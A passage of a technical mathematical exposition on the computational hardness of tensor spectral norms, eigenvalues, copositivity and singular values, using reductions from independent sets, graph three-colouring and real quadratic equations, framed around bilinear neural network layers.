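To prove this for order three, let S be a symmetric tensor with norm σ > 0. Among all triples of unit vectors with S(u, v, w) = σ, choose one whose sum u + v + w is as long as possible, and suppose that u and v differ. Fixing w leaves a symmetric matrix M with uᵀMv = σ. Since |Mx| ≤ σ for every unit vector x, we have Mv = σu and Mu = σv, so M(u + v) = σ(u + v). If p is the unit vector along u + v, then S(p, p, w) = σ. With a = |u + v|, the squared length of 2p + w exceeds that of u + v + w by (2 − a)(2 + a + 2p·w). Both factors are positive, so 2p + w is longer, which contradicts the choice of the triple.

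The remaining case is v = −u, where p does not exist. The triples (u, u, −w) and (−u, −u, −w) then also have the value σ, and at least one of them has a longer sum than (u, v, w). So u = v, and by the same argument v = w.

The theorem concerns absolute values. A cubic form changes sign when its input does, so its largest value and its largest absolute value on the unit sphere are equal. Bhattiprolu, Ghosh and colleagues (2016) point out in *Weak Decoupling, Polynomial Folds, and Approximate Optimization over the Sphere* that the two can differ for forms of even degree. For example, the quartic −|x|⁴ equals −1 everywhere on the unit sphere, so its largest value is −1 and its norm (the largest absolute value) is 1.

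### Nesterov's cubic

Let α be the size of a graph's largest independent set, a set of vertices with no edges between them. In 2003 Nesterov found a cubic form whose maximum determines α. It has a variable xᵢ for each vertex and a variable yᵢⱼ for each pair of vertices that no edge joins:

N(x, y) = the sum of xᵢxⱼyᵢⱼ over all non-adjacent pairs {i, j}.

All these variables together form one input, with |x|² + |y|² = 1. To find the maximum, let t = |y|², so that |x|² = 1 − t. For a fixed x, N is the dot product of y with the list of products xᵢxⱼ. The best y points along that list, which gives

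N = √t × √(the sum of xᵢ²xⱼ² over non-adjacent pairs).

The squares xᵢ² are nonnegative weights with total 1 − t. By the Motzkin-Straus theorem, applied with edges and non-edges swapped, the largest value of the sum is (1 − t)²(1 − 1/α)/2. It remains to maximise √t(1 − t), which has its peak of 2/(3√3) at t = 1/3. Hence

max N = (1/3)√(2/3) × √(1 − 1/α), or about 0.272 × √(1 − 1/α).

Hillar and Lim give this constant and warn in a footnote that Nesterov's original equation lacks a factor of 1/√2, an error that de Klerk's survey repeated.

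A path with three vertices is enough to check the formula. Only the two end vertices are non-adjacent, so α = 2 and N = x₁x₃y₁₃. The squares of these three variables add up to 1, so their product is largest when each equals 1/√3. The maximum is therefore about 0.192, which matches the formula. Without the factor of 1/√2, the formula would give 0.136. For three vertices with no edges, α = 3 and the maximum is 2/9, or about 0.222.

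The argument doesn't use the graph until the Motzkin-Straus step. For any bilinear layer f with norm ‖B‖, the cubic y·f(x) has maximum (2/(3√3))‖B‖, or about 0.385‖B‖, over unit vectors (x, y). The layer's output direction, y, is part of the cubic's input. So computing the maximum of one cubic output is at least as hard as computing the longest output of a bilinear layer.

Hillar and Lim scale the tensor differently. They put a 1 in all six arrangements of each triple, so the form is 6N, and for the path its maximum is 6 × 0.192, or 1.155. That is also the largest eigenvalue of the symmetric tensor, where an eigenvalue is the value of the form at a unit vector z with S(z, z, ·) = λz. In general the largest eigenvalue is

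λ = 2√((2/3)(1 − 1/α)).

A program that recognised eigenvalues could test the candidates for α = n, n − 1 and so on, where n is the number of vertices. The first candidate that is an eigenvalue gives α. Most of the candidates are irrational, so Hillar and Lim let the problem's input include numbers of the form a + b√d with a, b and d rational. Such inputs are unnecessary for the norm, because a rational threshold can separate two neighbouring candidates.

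It follows that the spectral norm, the largest eigenvalue and the best rank-one approximation are all NP-hard to compute for symmetric tensors of order three. Hillar and Lim note that this answers a question Brubaker and Vempala had asked in 2009. Nonnegative entries don't help either, since all the entries here are 0 or 1. (Nonnegative tensors do become easier if one measures the input's length in certain other ways.)

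None of these problems has an FPTAS unless P = NP. Bhattiprolu and colleagues draw the same conclusion from Nesterov's reduction. As with graph layers, the argument rules out only very accurate algorithms. A rough estimate is trivial here too, because the maximum lies between 0.192 and 0.272 for any graph with at least one non-adjacent pair.

### Can a quartic output be negative?

If two stacked bilinear layers compute the margin by which one class beats another, the margin is a quartic form, and the first class never loses if this form is nonnegative for every input. The corresponding question for a cubic form is trivial because f(−x) = −f(x), so a cubic form that isn't zero everywhere takes both signs. A quartic form satisfies f(−x) = f(x), so it can be positive for every nonzero x, and deciding whether it is ever negative is NP-hard.

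The proof starts from a symmetric matrix A and the quartic

f(x) = the sum over i and j of A[i,j] xᵢ²xⱼ².

Substituting yᵢ = xᵢ² turns f into yᵀAy, where y ranges over all vectors with nonnegative entries. So f is never negative exactly when yᵀAy ≥ 0 for every such y, in which case A is called *copositive*. Copositivity is weaker than having no negative eigenvalues, which requires yᵀAy ≥ 0 for all real vectors y and is easy to test. Hillar and Lim cite a 1987 result by Murty and Kabadi that deciding copositivity is NP-hard.

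The graph layers give another proof. For a graph and a whole number k, let A be the matrix with −1 for each edge and k − 1 everywhere else, including the diagonal. If the entries of y are nonnegative and add up to 1, then yᵀAy equals k − 1 minus k times the Motzkin-Straus sum, whose maximum is 1 − 1/ω, where ω is the clique number. So A is copositive exactly when ω is at most k. Its quartic is (k − 1)|x|⁴ − k|f(x)|², where f is the graph layer.

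The 5-cycle has ω = 2, so for k = 2 the quartic

F(x) = |x|⁴ − 2|f(x)|² = |x|⁴ − 4 × the sum of xᵢ²xⱼ² over the five edges

is never negative. That is the same fact as the bound √(1/2) on the layer's longest output. For the two-input layer f(x) = (x₁², 2x₁x₂), a single square was enough to certify the exact bound. Here no sum of squares equals F, however many squares one allows. Suppose F were a sum of squares of quadratic forms g. At (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) and (1, −1, 0, 0, 0) F is zero, so each g is zero at both points, and its coefficients of x₁² and x₂² must therefore be opposite. The same holds for every edge. Going once round a ring of five changes the sign five times, so each coefficient is minus itself and must be zero. But then no g² contains x₁⁴, while F does. The bound is still correct, and the proof of the Motzkin-Straus theorem establishes it, but this simple kind of certificate does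 not exist.

Hillar and Lim state their result for symmetric tensors, but the tensor they print isn't symmetric when A[i,j] is nonzero and i and j differ. It has the entry A[i,j] at position (i, j, i, j) and zero at (i, i, j, j). The symmetric tensor of the same quartic has A[i,j]/3 at all six arrangements of i, i, j, j. The result about signs still holds with this correction, because it depends only on the polynomial.

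The paper also covers a stricter property, that the quartic is a sum of fourth powers of linear functions, and the correction changes the construction for this case. The quartic should have this property exactly when A is *completely positive*, meaning that A = CCᵀ for some matrix C with nonnegative entries. Deciding whether A is completely positive is also NP-hard. The equivalence requires multiplying the off-diagonal entries of A by 3 before forming the quartic, because averaging (±c₁x₁ ± … ± cₙxₙ)⁴ over all choices of sign gives xᵢ⁴ the coefficient cᵢ⁴ and xᵢ²xⱼ² the coefficient 6cᵢ²cⱼ². The second coefficient is three times what CCᵀ alone would contribute.

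A program that computes norms could also decide whether any given quartic form f takes a negative value. Let c be the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients of f, so that c|x|⁴ − f(x) is never negative. The norm of this new quartic is c minus the minimum of f on the unit sphere, so it is greater than c exactly when f is negative somewhere.

### Equations over the real numbers

The same shift by a multiple of |x|⁴ can encode systems of equations. If q₁, …, q_r are quadratic forms, then q₁² + … + q_r² is never negative and is zero exactly where all the forms are zero. Majumdar (2026), in *Tensor Spectral Threshold is ∃ℝ-Hard*, uses this to show that deciding whether a tensor's norm reaches a given threshold is ∃ℝ-hard, and so probably harder than the problems in NP.

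The result concerns the complexity class ∃ℝ, the existential theory of the reals. This class contains every problem that reduces in polynomial time to deciding whether a list of polynomial equations and inequalities with integer coefficients has a solution in real numbers. *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (Schaefer, Cardinal and Miltzow, 2024) opens with the example of the art gallery problem, which is to find the smallest number of guards that can watch every point of a polygon. This problem is ∃ℝ-complete, meaning that it belongs to the class and is as hard as any problem in it.

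∃ℝ contains NP, because the equation p² = p forces a real variable to be 0 or 1, and such variables can encode any Boolean formula. Few researchers expect the two classes to be equal, though nobody has ruled it out. Problems in NP, such as Sudoku, have short solutions that can be checked quickly, but a solution to real equations may be irrational or enormous. For example, the equations x₁ = 2, x₂ = x₁², x₃ = x₂² and so on force xₙ to have about 2ⁿ⁻¹ binary digits.

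In 2024 the best upper bound on ∃ℝ was PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. AI systems improved on this bound in autumn 2026. *∃ℝ ⊆ CH* (Meiburg, 2026) gives a proof that ∃ℝ lies in the fourth level of the counting hierarchy, and ChatGPT produced almost all of that proof. The first level consists of problems that a randomised machine gets right more than half the time, even if only slightly, and each further level lets such machines use answers to problems in the level below. OpenAI released a similar proof, with a weaker bound, in the same weeks.

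Majumdar's construction takes symmetric matrices Q₁, …, Q_r and asks whether some unit vector z satisfies zᵀQᵢz = 0 for every i. Let C be the sum of the squares of all the entries of all the matrices, let B = C + 1, and define

p(z) = B|z|⁴ − the sum over i of (zᵀQᵢz)².

For a unit vector z, each (zᵀQᵢz)² is at most the sum of the squared entries of Qᵢ, so p(z) lies between 1 and B. It equals B exactly when z solves all the equations. Since p is positive, its largest value is also its largest absolute value, which by Banach's theorem is the norm of its symmetric tensor. The norm is therefore at least B if the equations have a common solution on the unit sphere, and below B otherwise.

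For the single equation z₁² = 2z₂², the squared entries of the matrix add up to 5, so B = 6. The quartic reaches 6 only where z₁ is √2 times z₂ in absolute value. The direction (3, 2) gives 5.994 and (99, 70) gives a value about 5 billionths below 6, but no direction with rational coordinates gives 6. So even when the norm reaches the threshold, it may be impossible to write down an input that attains it with finitely many digits.

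Proving that the threshold problem is ∃ℝ-hard requires that solving systems of homogeneous quadratic equations also be ∃ℝ-hard. For this step, Majumdar assumes an outside result, that deciding whether a polynomial of degree at most four has a zero in the box [−1, 1]ⁿ is ∃ℝ-hard. Schaefer and colleagues give the theorem for the box with no limit on the degree, and *Beyond the Existential Theory of the Reals* (2022) has versions with bounded degree.

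We can convert the equations on the box into homogeneous quadratic equations in three steps. First, we replace each product uv of two variables with a new variable w and add the equation w = uv. Products of numbers between −1 and 1 stay in that range, and repeating this step reduces every equation to degree at most two. Next, we introduce a variable x₀ that stands for 1 and multiply lower-degree terms by it until they have degree two, so w = uv becomes x₀w = uv. Finally, for each variable w other than x₀, we add a variable s and the equation w² + s² = x₀², which keeps w/x₀ between −1 and 1 when x₀ ≠ 0. If x₀ = 0, these last equations force all the other variables to be zero. Any nonzero solution therefore has x₀ ≠ 0, and dividing it by x₀ gives a solution of the original problem.

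Majumdar's printed version leaves out the factor x₀ in x₀w = uv, so those equations aren't homogeneous and the rescaling in the proof fails. It also leaves out the box equations for the new variables. The proof works once both are added, but its conclusion was already known. *The Complexity of Tensor Rank* (2016) cites an earlier proof that deciding whether homogeneous quadratic equations have a nonzero real solution is ∃ℝ-complete. The hard systems must have many equations, because *When a system of real quadratic equations has a solution* (2021) notes that the problem can be decided in polynomial time for any fixed number of quadratic equations.

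The threshold problem belongs to ∃ℝ, though Majumdar does not claim this, because it amounts to deciding whether some real x satisfies |x|² = 1 and f(x)² ≥ θ², where θ is the threshold. The problem is therefore ∃ℝ-complete for symmetric tensors of order four.

### Other orders and other versions

The second half of Majumdar's paper extends the result to general tensors, for which the problem is no easier because they include the symmetric ones. By Banach's theorem, the result also holds when each slot has its own unit vector. Deciding whether the norm equals the threshold B is also ∃ℝ-hard, because the norm in the construction never exceeds B.

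For a higher order d, Majumdar multiplies p(z) by d − 4 new variables. The proof tests this polynomial on an input with norm greater than 1, but the idea is sound. The best unit input gives z a squared norm of 4/d and each new variable a square of 1/d, so the maximum is 16d^(−d/2) times the maximum of p. This factor is 2/27 at d = 6, but it is irrational for most odd d, which is awkward when the threshold has to be rational. If the tensor need not be symmetric, it is simpler to add slots of dimension one, as Hou and So do for NP-hardness.

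Majumdar lists order three as not covered. The certificate for the layer f(x) = (x₁², 2x₁x₂) suggests how to cover it. Rearranged, it reads

3|f(x)|² = 4|x|⁴ − (x₁² − 2x₂²)².

The right-hand side is Majumdar's quartic for the equation x₁² = 2x₂², with 4 in place of 6, and the left-hand side is the squared output of a bilinear layer. The same thing works for any quadratic form q. Choose a whole number c large enough that c|z|² − q(z) and c|z|² + q(z) are both sums of squares of linear functions. Their product is c²|z|⁴ − q(z)². Multiplied out, it becomes a sum of terms (ℓ(z)m(z))² with ℓ and m linear, and one hidden unit can compute each ℓ(z)m(z). (A coefficient such as 3 becomes three identical outputs, so q should have small whole-number coefficients, which a few extra variables can always arrange.)

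Doing this for every equation in a system gives one bilinear layer. Its longest output has length √(c₁² + … + c_r²) if the equations have a common nonzero solution, and is shorter if they don't. Adding outputs equal to |z|² makes the sum under the root a perfect square. It is therefore also ∃ℝ-hard to decide whether a bilinear layer's longest output has length at least a given whole number.

### Exact thresholds and approximate answers

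None of this makes the norm harder to approximate. In Majumdar's construction the answer "B" is nearly right for every system, solvable or not. Let m be the number of variables. Over the unit sphere, the average of (zᵀQz)² is

(2‖Q‖² + (tr Q)²)/(m(m + 2)),

where ‖Q‖² is the sum of the squared entries and tr Q the sum of the diagonal ones. Since (tr Q)² is at most m‖Q‖², the average is at most ‖Q‖²/m. The average of p is then at least B − C/m, and so the norm is always more than (1 − 1/m)B. With a thousand variables, reporting B without looking at the equations gives an error below 0.1 per cent. All the difficulty is in telling B from numbers just below it.

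Those numbers can be extremely close to B. Majumdar describes the gap between solvable and unsolvable systems as a constant that makes the reduction numerically stable, but the gap depends on the system. Consider eleven variables x₀, …, x₁₀ with the equations

x₀² = 2x₀x₁, x₀x₂ = x₁², x₀x₃ = x₂², …, x₀x₁₀ = x₉², x₁₀² = 0.

The equations have no nonzero solution. Setting x₀ = 0 makes all the other variables zero, and setting x₀ = 1 forces x₁ = 1/2, x₂ = 1/4, x₃ = 1/16 and so on to x₁₀ = 2^(−512), which isn't zero as the last equation requires. So the norm is below B, which is 18.5 here. But the values for x₀ = 1 satisfy every equation except the last, and miss that one by only 2^(−1024), so the norm is within 10^(−308) of 18.5. A program that computed the norm to 300 decimal places still could not determine whether the equations have a nonzero solution.

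Schaefer and colleagues mention more generally that finding an approximate zero of a polynomial is as hard as finding an exact one if the allowed error is doubly exponentially small. Safety bounds on networks don't require such accuracy. The graph reductions prove hardness for a class that is probably easier, but they are more informative about approximation because their gaps are wide enough to exclude an FPTAS.

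Real equations can become much easier to solve when a fixed error is allowed. *Approximating the Existential Theory of the Reals* describes an algorithm that finds approximate eigenvalues and eigenvectors of order-three tensors, or determines that there are none, in quasi-polynomial time (a running time like n^(log n)). The algorithm requires bounded entries and a bounded convex region to search.

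For some other problems, ∃ℝ-hardness does extend to approximation. *Probabilistically checkable proofs for the Existential Theory of the Reals* (Stade, 2026) proves that MAX-ETR-INV, a problem about satisfying constraints on real variables, is ∃ℝ-hard to approximate to within some constant factor. Extending this to tensor norms would take a different construction from Majumdar's, one that keeps the norms for unsolvable systems well below those for solvable ones.

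## Tensor eigenvalues and inputs that a layer maps to zero: graph colouring

A form reaches its maximum on the unit sphere at a stationary point, where a short step of length t along the sphere changes the value by only about t². Lim and Qi defined tensor eigenvalues as the values at all such points. For a bilinear layer, the definition covers the inputs whose direction the layer preserves and those it maps to zero. Deciding whether a layer maps any nonzero input to zero is NP-hard, because such inputs can encode the three-colourings of a graph.

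### Two kinds of eigenvalue

Let S be a symmetric tensor of order three, and write S(x, x) for the vector whose k-th entry is the sum over i and j of s[i,j,k] xᵢxⱼ. The gradient of the cubic S(x, x, x) is 3S(x, x). At a stationary point on the unit sphere the gradient has no component along the sphere, so it is a multiple of x, and

S(x, x) = λx

for some number λ. Taking the dot product with x shows that λ is the value of the cubic at that point. Hillar and Lim call λ an ℓ²-eigenvalue, because the constraint fixes the sum of the squares. Fixing the sum of the cubes instead makes the gradient a multiple of (x₁², …, xₙ²), and the equation for the k-th entry becomes

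the sum over i and j of s[i,j,k] xᵢxⱼ = λxₖ².

This defines ℓ³-eigenvalues. Lim notes that for symmetric tensors, ℓ²- and ℓ³-eigenvalues match what Qi calls Z-eigenvalues and H-eigenvalues, respectively. Doubling x doubles its ℓ²-eigenvalue but leaves its ℓ³-eigenvalue unchanged. The two equations are the same when λ = 0.

Singular values come from the same recipe with a separate unit vector in each slot. The stationary values σ of A(u, v, w) satisfy

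A(·, v, w) = σu, A(u, ·, w) = σv, A(u, v, ·) = σw,

where the dot marks the slot left open. The ℓ³ version has the squares of the entries of u, v and w on the right-hand sides.

Hillar and Lim define the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of any n × n × n tensor, symmetric or not, by the equation S(x, x) = λx. For a bilinear layer with as many outputs as inputs, B(x, x) is the output f(x), so the equation becomes f(x) = λx. The layer from the start, f(x) = (x₁², 2x₁x₂), has two eigenvectors: (1, 0), which it maps to itself (λ = 1), and (0, 1), which it maps to zero (λ = 0).

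Its tensor isn't symmetric, so a stationary point of the cubic x·f(x) on the unit circle need not be an eigenvector. The cubic's maximum there, about 1.089, is at an input that isn't one. No eigenvalue exceeds the norm, because a unit eigenvector with eigenvalue λ gives an output of length |λ|. But the largest eigenvalue can be smaller than the norm, and here it is 1 while the norm is 1.155. The two are guaranteed to be equal only for symmetric tensors.

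### How many eigenvectors there are

The layer f(x) = (x₁², …, xₙ²) squares each input separately, and its tensor is symmetric. The eigenvalue equation says that xᵢ² = λxᵢ for every i, so each coordinate is either 0 or λ. Choosing which coordinates are nonzero fixes the eigenvector up to scaling, which gives 2ⁿ − 1 eigenvectors, one for each nonempty set of coordinates. If the set has k members, the unit eigenvector has k entries equal to 1/√k, and its eigenvalue is 1/√k. (Reversing the sign of the vector reverses the sign of the eigenvalue.)

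For n = 3 there are three eigenvectors with eigenvalue 1, three with 0.707 and one with 0.577. Only the three with eigenvalue 1 are local maxima of the cubic x₁³ + x₂³ + x₃³. With twenty inputs there are more than a million eigenvectors but only twenty different positive eigenvalues. In the ℓ³ version, the equation for the same layer is xᵢ² = λxᵢ², which holds for every x when λ = 1. Every nonzero vector is then an eigenvector, as it is for the identity matrix.

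Cartwright and Sturmfels, in *The Number of Eigenvalues of a Tensor* (2010), count the eigenvectors of a generic tensor, meaning any tensor outside a negligible set. At order three the count is again 2ⁿ − 1, if we allow complex eigenvectors. If we rescale each eigenvector so that λ = 1, the eigenvectors become the nonzero solutions of f(x) = x, a system of n quadratic equations. By Bézout's theorem, such a system generically has 2ⁿ complex solutions, one of which is x = 0. At order d the same argument gives ((d − 1)ⁿ − 1)/(d − 2). So the squaring layer has the generic number of eigenvectors, and all of them are real.

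*The product of the eigenvalues of a symmetric tensor* (2018) quotes a companion theorem by Cartwright and Sturmfels that bounds the number of distinct eigenvalues of a symmetric tensor. For odd orders, the theorem counts λ and −λ as one pair. The squaring layer has only n such pairs, so a tensor can have very many eigenvectors but very few eigenvalues.

Exceptional tensors can have more or fewer eigenvectors. Every nonzero vector is an eigenvector of the layer f(x) = x₁x, which multiplies the input by its first coordinate. The two-input layer above has two eigenvectors instead of three, because its zero counts twice.

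No algorithm can list 2ⁿ − 1 vectors in polynomial time, so Hillar and Lim ask only whether a given number λ is an eigenvalue. With the ℓ² definition, there are two cases, λ ≠ 0 and λ = 0. If f(x) = λx with λ ≠ 0, rescaling x produces any other nonzero eigenvalue, so we can take λ = 1 and ask whether the layer has a nonzero fixed point. If λ = 0, the question is whether the layer maps some nonzero input to zero.

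Every f maps some nonzero input to zero, has an eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue, or both. Suppose f maps no nonzero input to zero. Then f(x)/|f(x)| is a continuous map from the unit sphere to itself that sends x and −x to the same point, and by a standard result in topology, such a map has a fixed point. At that point f(x) = |f(x)|x, so x is an eigenvector. If f does map a nonzero input to zero, that input is an eigenvector with eigenvalue zero. Every order-three tensor therefore has a real eigenvector, a fact that Hillar and Lim cite.

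### Colours as cube roots of one

It is NP-complete to decide whether a graph's vertices can be coloured with three colours so that no two neighbours share a colour. Hillar and Lim's Theorem 1.3 reduces this problem to deciding whether 0 is an eigenvalue of a tensor, using an idea they trace to a 1982 thesis by Bayer.

Let the colours be the three complex cube roots of 1, namely 1, α and α², where α = −1/2 + (√3/2)i. A colouring of v vertices is then a list of complex numbers x₁, …, x_v with xᵢ³ = 1. That equation is cubic and has a constant term, whereas a layer without biases only offers quadratic forms. Hillar and Lim therefore add an unknown yᵢ for each vertex and one shared unknown z that stands for 1, with the equations

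xᵢyᵢ = z², yᵢz = xᵢ², xᵢz = yᵢ².

If z = 0, these equations make every xᵢ and yᵢ zero. So a nonzero solution has z ≠ 0, and we can rescale it to have z = 1. Then yᵢ = xᵢ² and xᵢyᵢ = 1, so xᵢ³ = 1.

For an edge between i and j, the equation is

xᵢ² + xᵢxⱼ + xⱼ² = 0.

The edge equation for vertices i and j requires the second factor in xᵢ³ − xⱼ³ = (xᵢ − xⱼ)(xᵢ² + xᵢxⱼ + xⱼ²) to be zero. The left-hand side is 1 − 1 = 0, so if the colours differ, the first factor is not zero and the second must be. If the colours match, the second factor equals 3xᵢ², which is not zero. The edge equations therefore all hold exactly when the colouring is proper.

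In the general proof, Hillar and Lim reduce the number of equations by adding up the edge polynomials around each vertex i. Errors cannot cancel in this sum, because every conflict at vertex i contributes the same number, 3xᵢ². With r conflicts the sum is 3rxᵢ², which is zero only if r = 0. A graph with v vertices then needs 4v equations in 2v + 1 unknowns.

The inputs of a layer are real, so the next step is to write xᵢ = aᵢ + bᵢi and split each equation into its real and imaginary parts. Both parts are again quadratic forms. The edge equation, for example, becomes

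aᵢ² − bᵢ² + aᵢaⱼ − bᵢbⱼ + aⱼ² − bⱼ² = 0 and 2aᵢbᵢ + aᵢbⱼ + aⱼbᵢ + 2aⱼbⱼ = 0.

There are now more equations than unknowns, but f(x) = λx requires equal numbers of outputs and inputs. Hillar and Lim equalise them by adding spare inputs w₁, w₂, … and one extra output, w₁² + w₂² + …. Over the real numbers, this output is zero only if all the spare inputs are zero, so the additions create no new solutions. This does not work over the complex numbers, where 1² + i² = 0.

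### Four vertices and 35 equations

Hillar and Lim work through the example of a ring of four vertices with a chord between vertices 1 and 3. They write yᵢ = cᵢ + dᵢi and keep z as a single real unknown, u. Each vertex has four real unknowns and six equations, and each of the five edges adds two equations. Including u, there are 17 unknowns and 34 equations. Adding 18 spare inputs and the one equation for them gives 35 unknowns and 35 equations.

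Up to scaling, this layer maps exactly six inputs to zero. Vertices 1 and 3 are neighbours and must differ, and vertices 2 and 4 are both adjacent to them, so both take the third colour. There are 3 × 2 = 6 ways to choose the colours. One solution is x₁ = α², x₂ = 1, x₃ = α, x₄ = 1. For the edge between 1 and 2 it gives α⁴ + α² + 1 = α + α² + 1 = 0, as required. (The printed list of polynomials has a slip in the imaginary part for the edge between 1 and 3, with a₂b₁ where a₃b₁ belongs. With the slip, this solution would not satisfy the system.)

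If we add the missing edge between vertices 2 and 4, every pair of vertices is joined. The four vertices then need four different colours, so the enlarged system has no nonzero real solution.

Because z is real, each proper colouring corresponds to exactly one eigenvector up to scaling. If z were complex, multiplying a solution by any nonzero complex number would give another solution, and each colouring would correspond to infinitely many different real directions. With z real, counting the real eigenvectors with eigenvalue 0 also counts the colourings. Hillar and Lim conclude in Corollary 1.16 that counting real eigenvectors is #P-hard, where #P is the class of problems that ask for the number of solutions to a problem in NP. The generic count 2ⁿ − 1 does not give the number of real eigenvectors, because it includes complex ones and these tensors are not generic.

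Theorem 1.3 only treats λ = 0, but a small addition extends it to nonzero eigenvalues. Let g be any list of quadratic forms in x. Take a layer with inputs x, y and s, where y has one entry for each form and s is a single number, and let

f(x, y, s) = (sx, sy + g(x), |x|²).

At a fixed point, x = sx, y = sy + g(x) and s = |x|². If x = 0, then s = 0, so y = 0. If x ≠ 0, then s = 1, and the second equation becomes g(x) = 0. Conversely, any unit vector x with g(x) = 0 gives a fixed point with y = 0 and s = 1. So the layer has a nonzero fixed point exactly when the forms in g have a common nonzero zero, and deciding whether 1 is an eigenvalue is also NP-hard.

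### Is the eigenvalue problem in NP?

In 2013 Hillar and Lim left open whether the problem is NP-complete, which would require every "yes" answer to have a proof that a computer can check quickly. The obvious proof is the eigenvector, which works well for a colouring layer because its coordinates are simple numbers that encode a colouring. For other tensors the coordinates may be roots of polynomials with enormous coefficients, and Hillar and Lim had no useful bound on their size.

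*The Complexity of Tensor Rank* shows that deciding whether 0 is a real eigenvalue of a tensor is ∃ℝ-complete. The problem is equivalent to deciding whether a system of homogeneous quadratic equations has a nonzero real solution, because any such system can be padded into a square one. It is therefore in NP only if NP = ∃ℝ, which is still open, though few researchers expect it. In 2024, Schaefer and colleagues listed as open whether the eigenvalue problem is still ∃ℝ-complete for symmetric tensors.

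*The Complexity of Tensor Rank* also corrects a remark by Hillar and Lim about equations with constant terms. They make such a system homogeneous with an extra unknown z and then add the equation x₁² + … + xₙ² = z². When z = 1, the added equation allows only solutions of length 1. For instance, the equation x = 2 becomes xz = 2z² together with x² = z², which has no nonzero solution. A correct version needs a bound, known in advance, on the size of a solution. Theorem 1.3 is unaffected because the equations in the colouring proof are homogeneous from the start, so the proof doesn't use the remark.

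### An error of three quarters

Suppose somebody guarantees that 0 is an eigenvalue and asks only for a rough eigenvector. Hillar and Lim measure the error in ratios of coordinates, because rescaling an eigenvector doesn't change them. An approximation x̂ is within ε of the eigenvector x if

|x̂ᵢ/x̂ⱼ − xᵢ/xⱼ| < ε for all i and j with xⱼ ≠ 0.

Theorem 1.5 says that finding such an x̂ is NP-hard even for ε = 3/4.

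The bound of 3/4 comes from the positions of the cube roots of 1 in the complex plane. The real part is 1 for the root 1 and −1/2 for the other two, so the gap is 3/2, and an error below 3/4 keeps the two cases on opposite sides of the midpoint, 1/4. The imaginary parts of α and α² are about 0.866 and −0.866, so an error below 3/4 cannot change their signs. Dividing the approximate aᵢ and bᵢ by the approximate u gives two ratios that determine the colour of vertex i. If the first ratio is above 1/4, the colour is 1. Otherwise, the colour is α if the second ratio is positive and α² if it is negative.

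A fast approximation algorithm would therefore let us decide whether a given graph has a proper three-colouring. We would run it on the graph's layer, stop it when its time limit runs out, read off a colouring and check every edge. The check succeeds if the graph has a proper colouring, because the algorithm's guarantee then holds, and otherwise fails whatever the algorithm returns.

The hardness result for the spectral norm covers only errors that shrink as the tensor grows, whereas the error here is a large constant. Unless P = NP, this rules out even an approximation scheme whose running time is polynomial for each fixed ε but grows very quickly as ε shrinks.

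But the theorem is about eigenvectors for an eigenvalue fixed in advance, not about finding any eigenvector. In the four-vertex layer, the last output is w₁² + … + w₁₈² and the last input is w₁₈. Setting w₁₈ = 1 and every other input to zero makes the last output 1 and the others zero, so this input is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1. The padding supplies such an eigenvector for every graph, so finding it gives no information about colourings.

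The theorem also measures how close x̂ is to a true eigenvector, not how close f(x̂) is to zero. Suppose a graph has 1,000 vertices, all the same colour, and 2,000 edges, each with a separate pair of outputs. All 2,000 edges are in conflict, and each contributes an output of 3. But the input, with xᵢ = yᵢ = u = 1, has squared length 2,001, so scaling it to unit length gives an output of length 3√2000/2001, or about 0.067. The input with u = 1 and everything else zero gives an output of length √1000, or about 31.6. So the worst possible colouring gives an output of only about 0.2 per cent of the layer's norm, even if the graph has no proper colouring.

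For this reason the theorem doesn't conflict with the quasi-polynomial algorithm in *Approximating the Existential Theory of the Reals*, which accepts any pair (λ, x) that nearly satisfies the eigenvalue equation, even if there is no exact solution nearby. The colouring reduction applies in full to deciding whether an exact zero exists, but it gives little information about how hard it is to find an input that a layer maps nearly to zero.

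### Zero as a singular value

A square matrix M has 0 as a singular value when nonzero vectors u and v satisfy Mv = 0 and uᵀM = 0, which happens exactly when det M = 0. An order-three tensor A has 0 as a singular value, and is called *degenerate*, when nonzero vectors u, v and w satisfy A(·, v, w) = 0, A(u, ·, w) = 0 and A(u, v, ·) = 0. In a bilinear layer, the first condition means that the layer maps the input pair (v, w) to zero. The other two mean that the output has no component along u whenever the first input is v or the second is w.

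Hillar and Lim's Theorem 1.7 states that deciding whether a fixed rational number σ is a singular value is NP-hard. For σ = 0, the proof reuses the colouring equations, with v in one slot and w in the other. Extra equations vᵢwⱼ = vⱼwᵢ for every pair i, j force w to be a multiple of v, which reduces the system to the original colouring equations. For a graph with n vertices, this takes n(2n + 5) equations, so u has n(2n + 5) entries. The remaining conditions are only 4n + 2 linear equations on u, fewer than its number of entries, so they always have a nonzero solution. The tensor is therefore degenerate over the complex numbers exactly when the graph has a proper three-colouring. Splitting into real and imaginary parts gives the real case. Nonzero σ requires a different proof, which uses the clique tensors.

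The tolerance of 3/4 also applies to approximating real singular vectors for σ = 0. For complex vectors, the tolerance rises to √3/2, half the distance between two cube roots of 1.

Majumdar (2026), in *∃ℝ-Completeness of Tensor Degeneracy and a Derandomization Barrier for Hyperdeterminants*, shows that deciding real degeneracy is ∃ℝ-complete and gives a shorter way to supply u. Adding one output that is always zero lets u point along that output, which satisfies both conditions on u. The remaining problem is to find nonzero v and w that satisfy a list of bilinear equations. These equations can again force v and w to be parallel and encode any system of homogeneous quadratic equations.

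### The hyperdeterminant conjecture

The determinant detects degenerate matrices. In 1845, Cayley found a similar polynomial in the entries of a 2 × 2 × 2 tensor, known as the hyperdeterminant. It has twelve terms and is zero exactly when the tensor is degenerate over the complex numbers. The hyperdeterminant for 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 tensors has nearly 2.9 million terms (Narayanan, 2025, *Hyperdeterminants are hard in four dimensions*).

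Gelfand, Kapranov and Zelevinsky proved that a three-dimensional tensor has a hyperdeterminant exactly when each dimension is at most the sum of the other two minus 1. The corresponding condition for a matrix is that it is square. Hillar and Lim conjecture that it is NP-hard to decide whether the hyperdeterminant is zero, but their reduction can't prove this because the tensors it produces may not have one. For the four-vertex graph, the tensor is 52 × 9 × 9, and 52 exceeds 9 + 9 − 1 = 17. Such a tensor can still be degenerate, but no single polynomial detects this.

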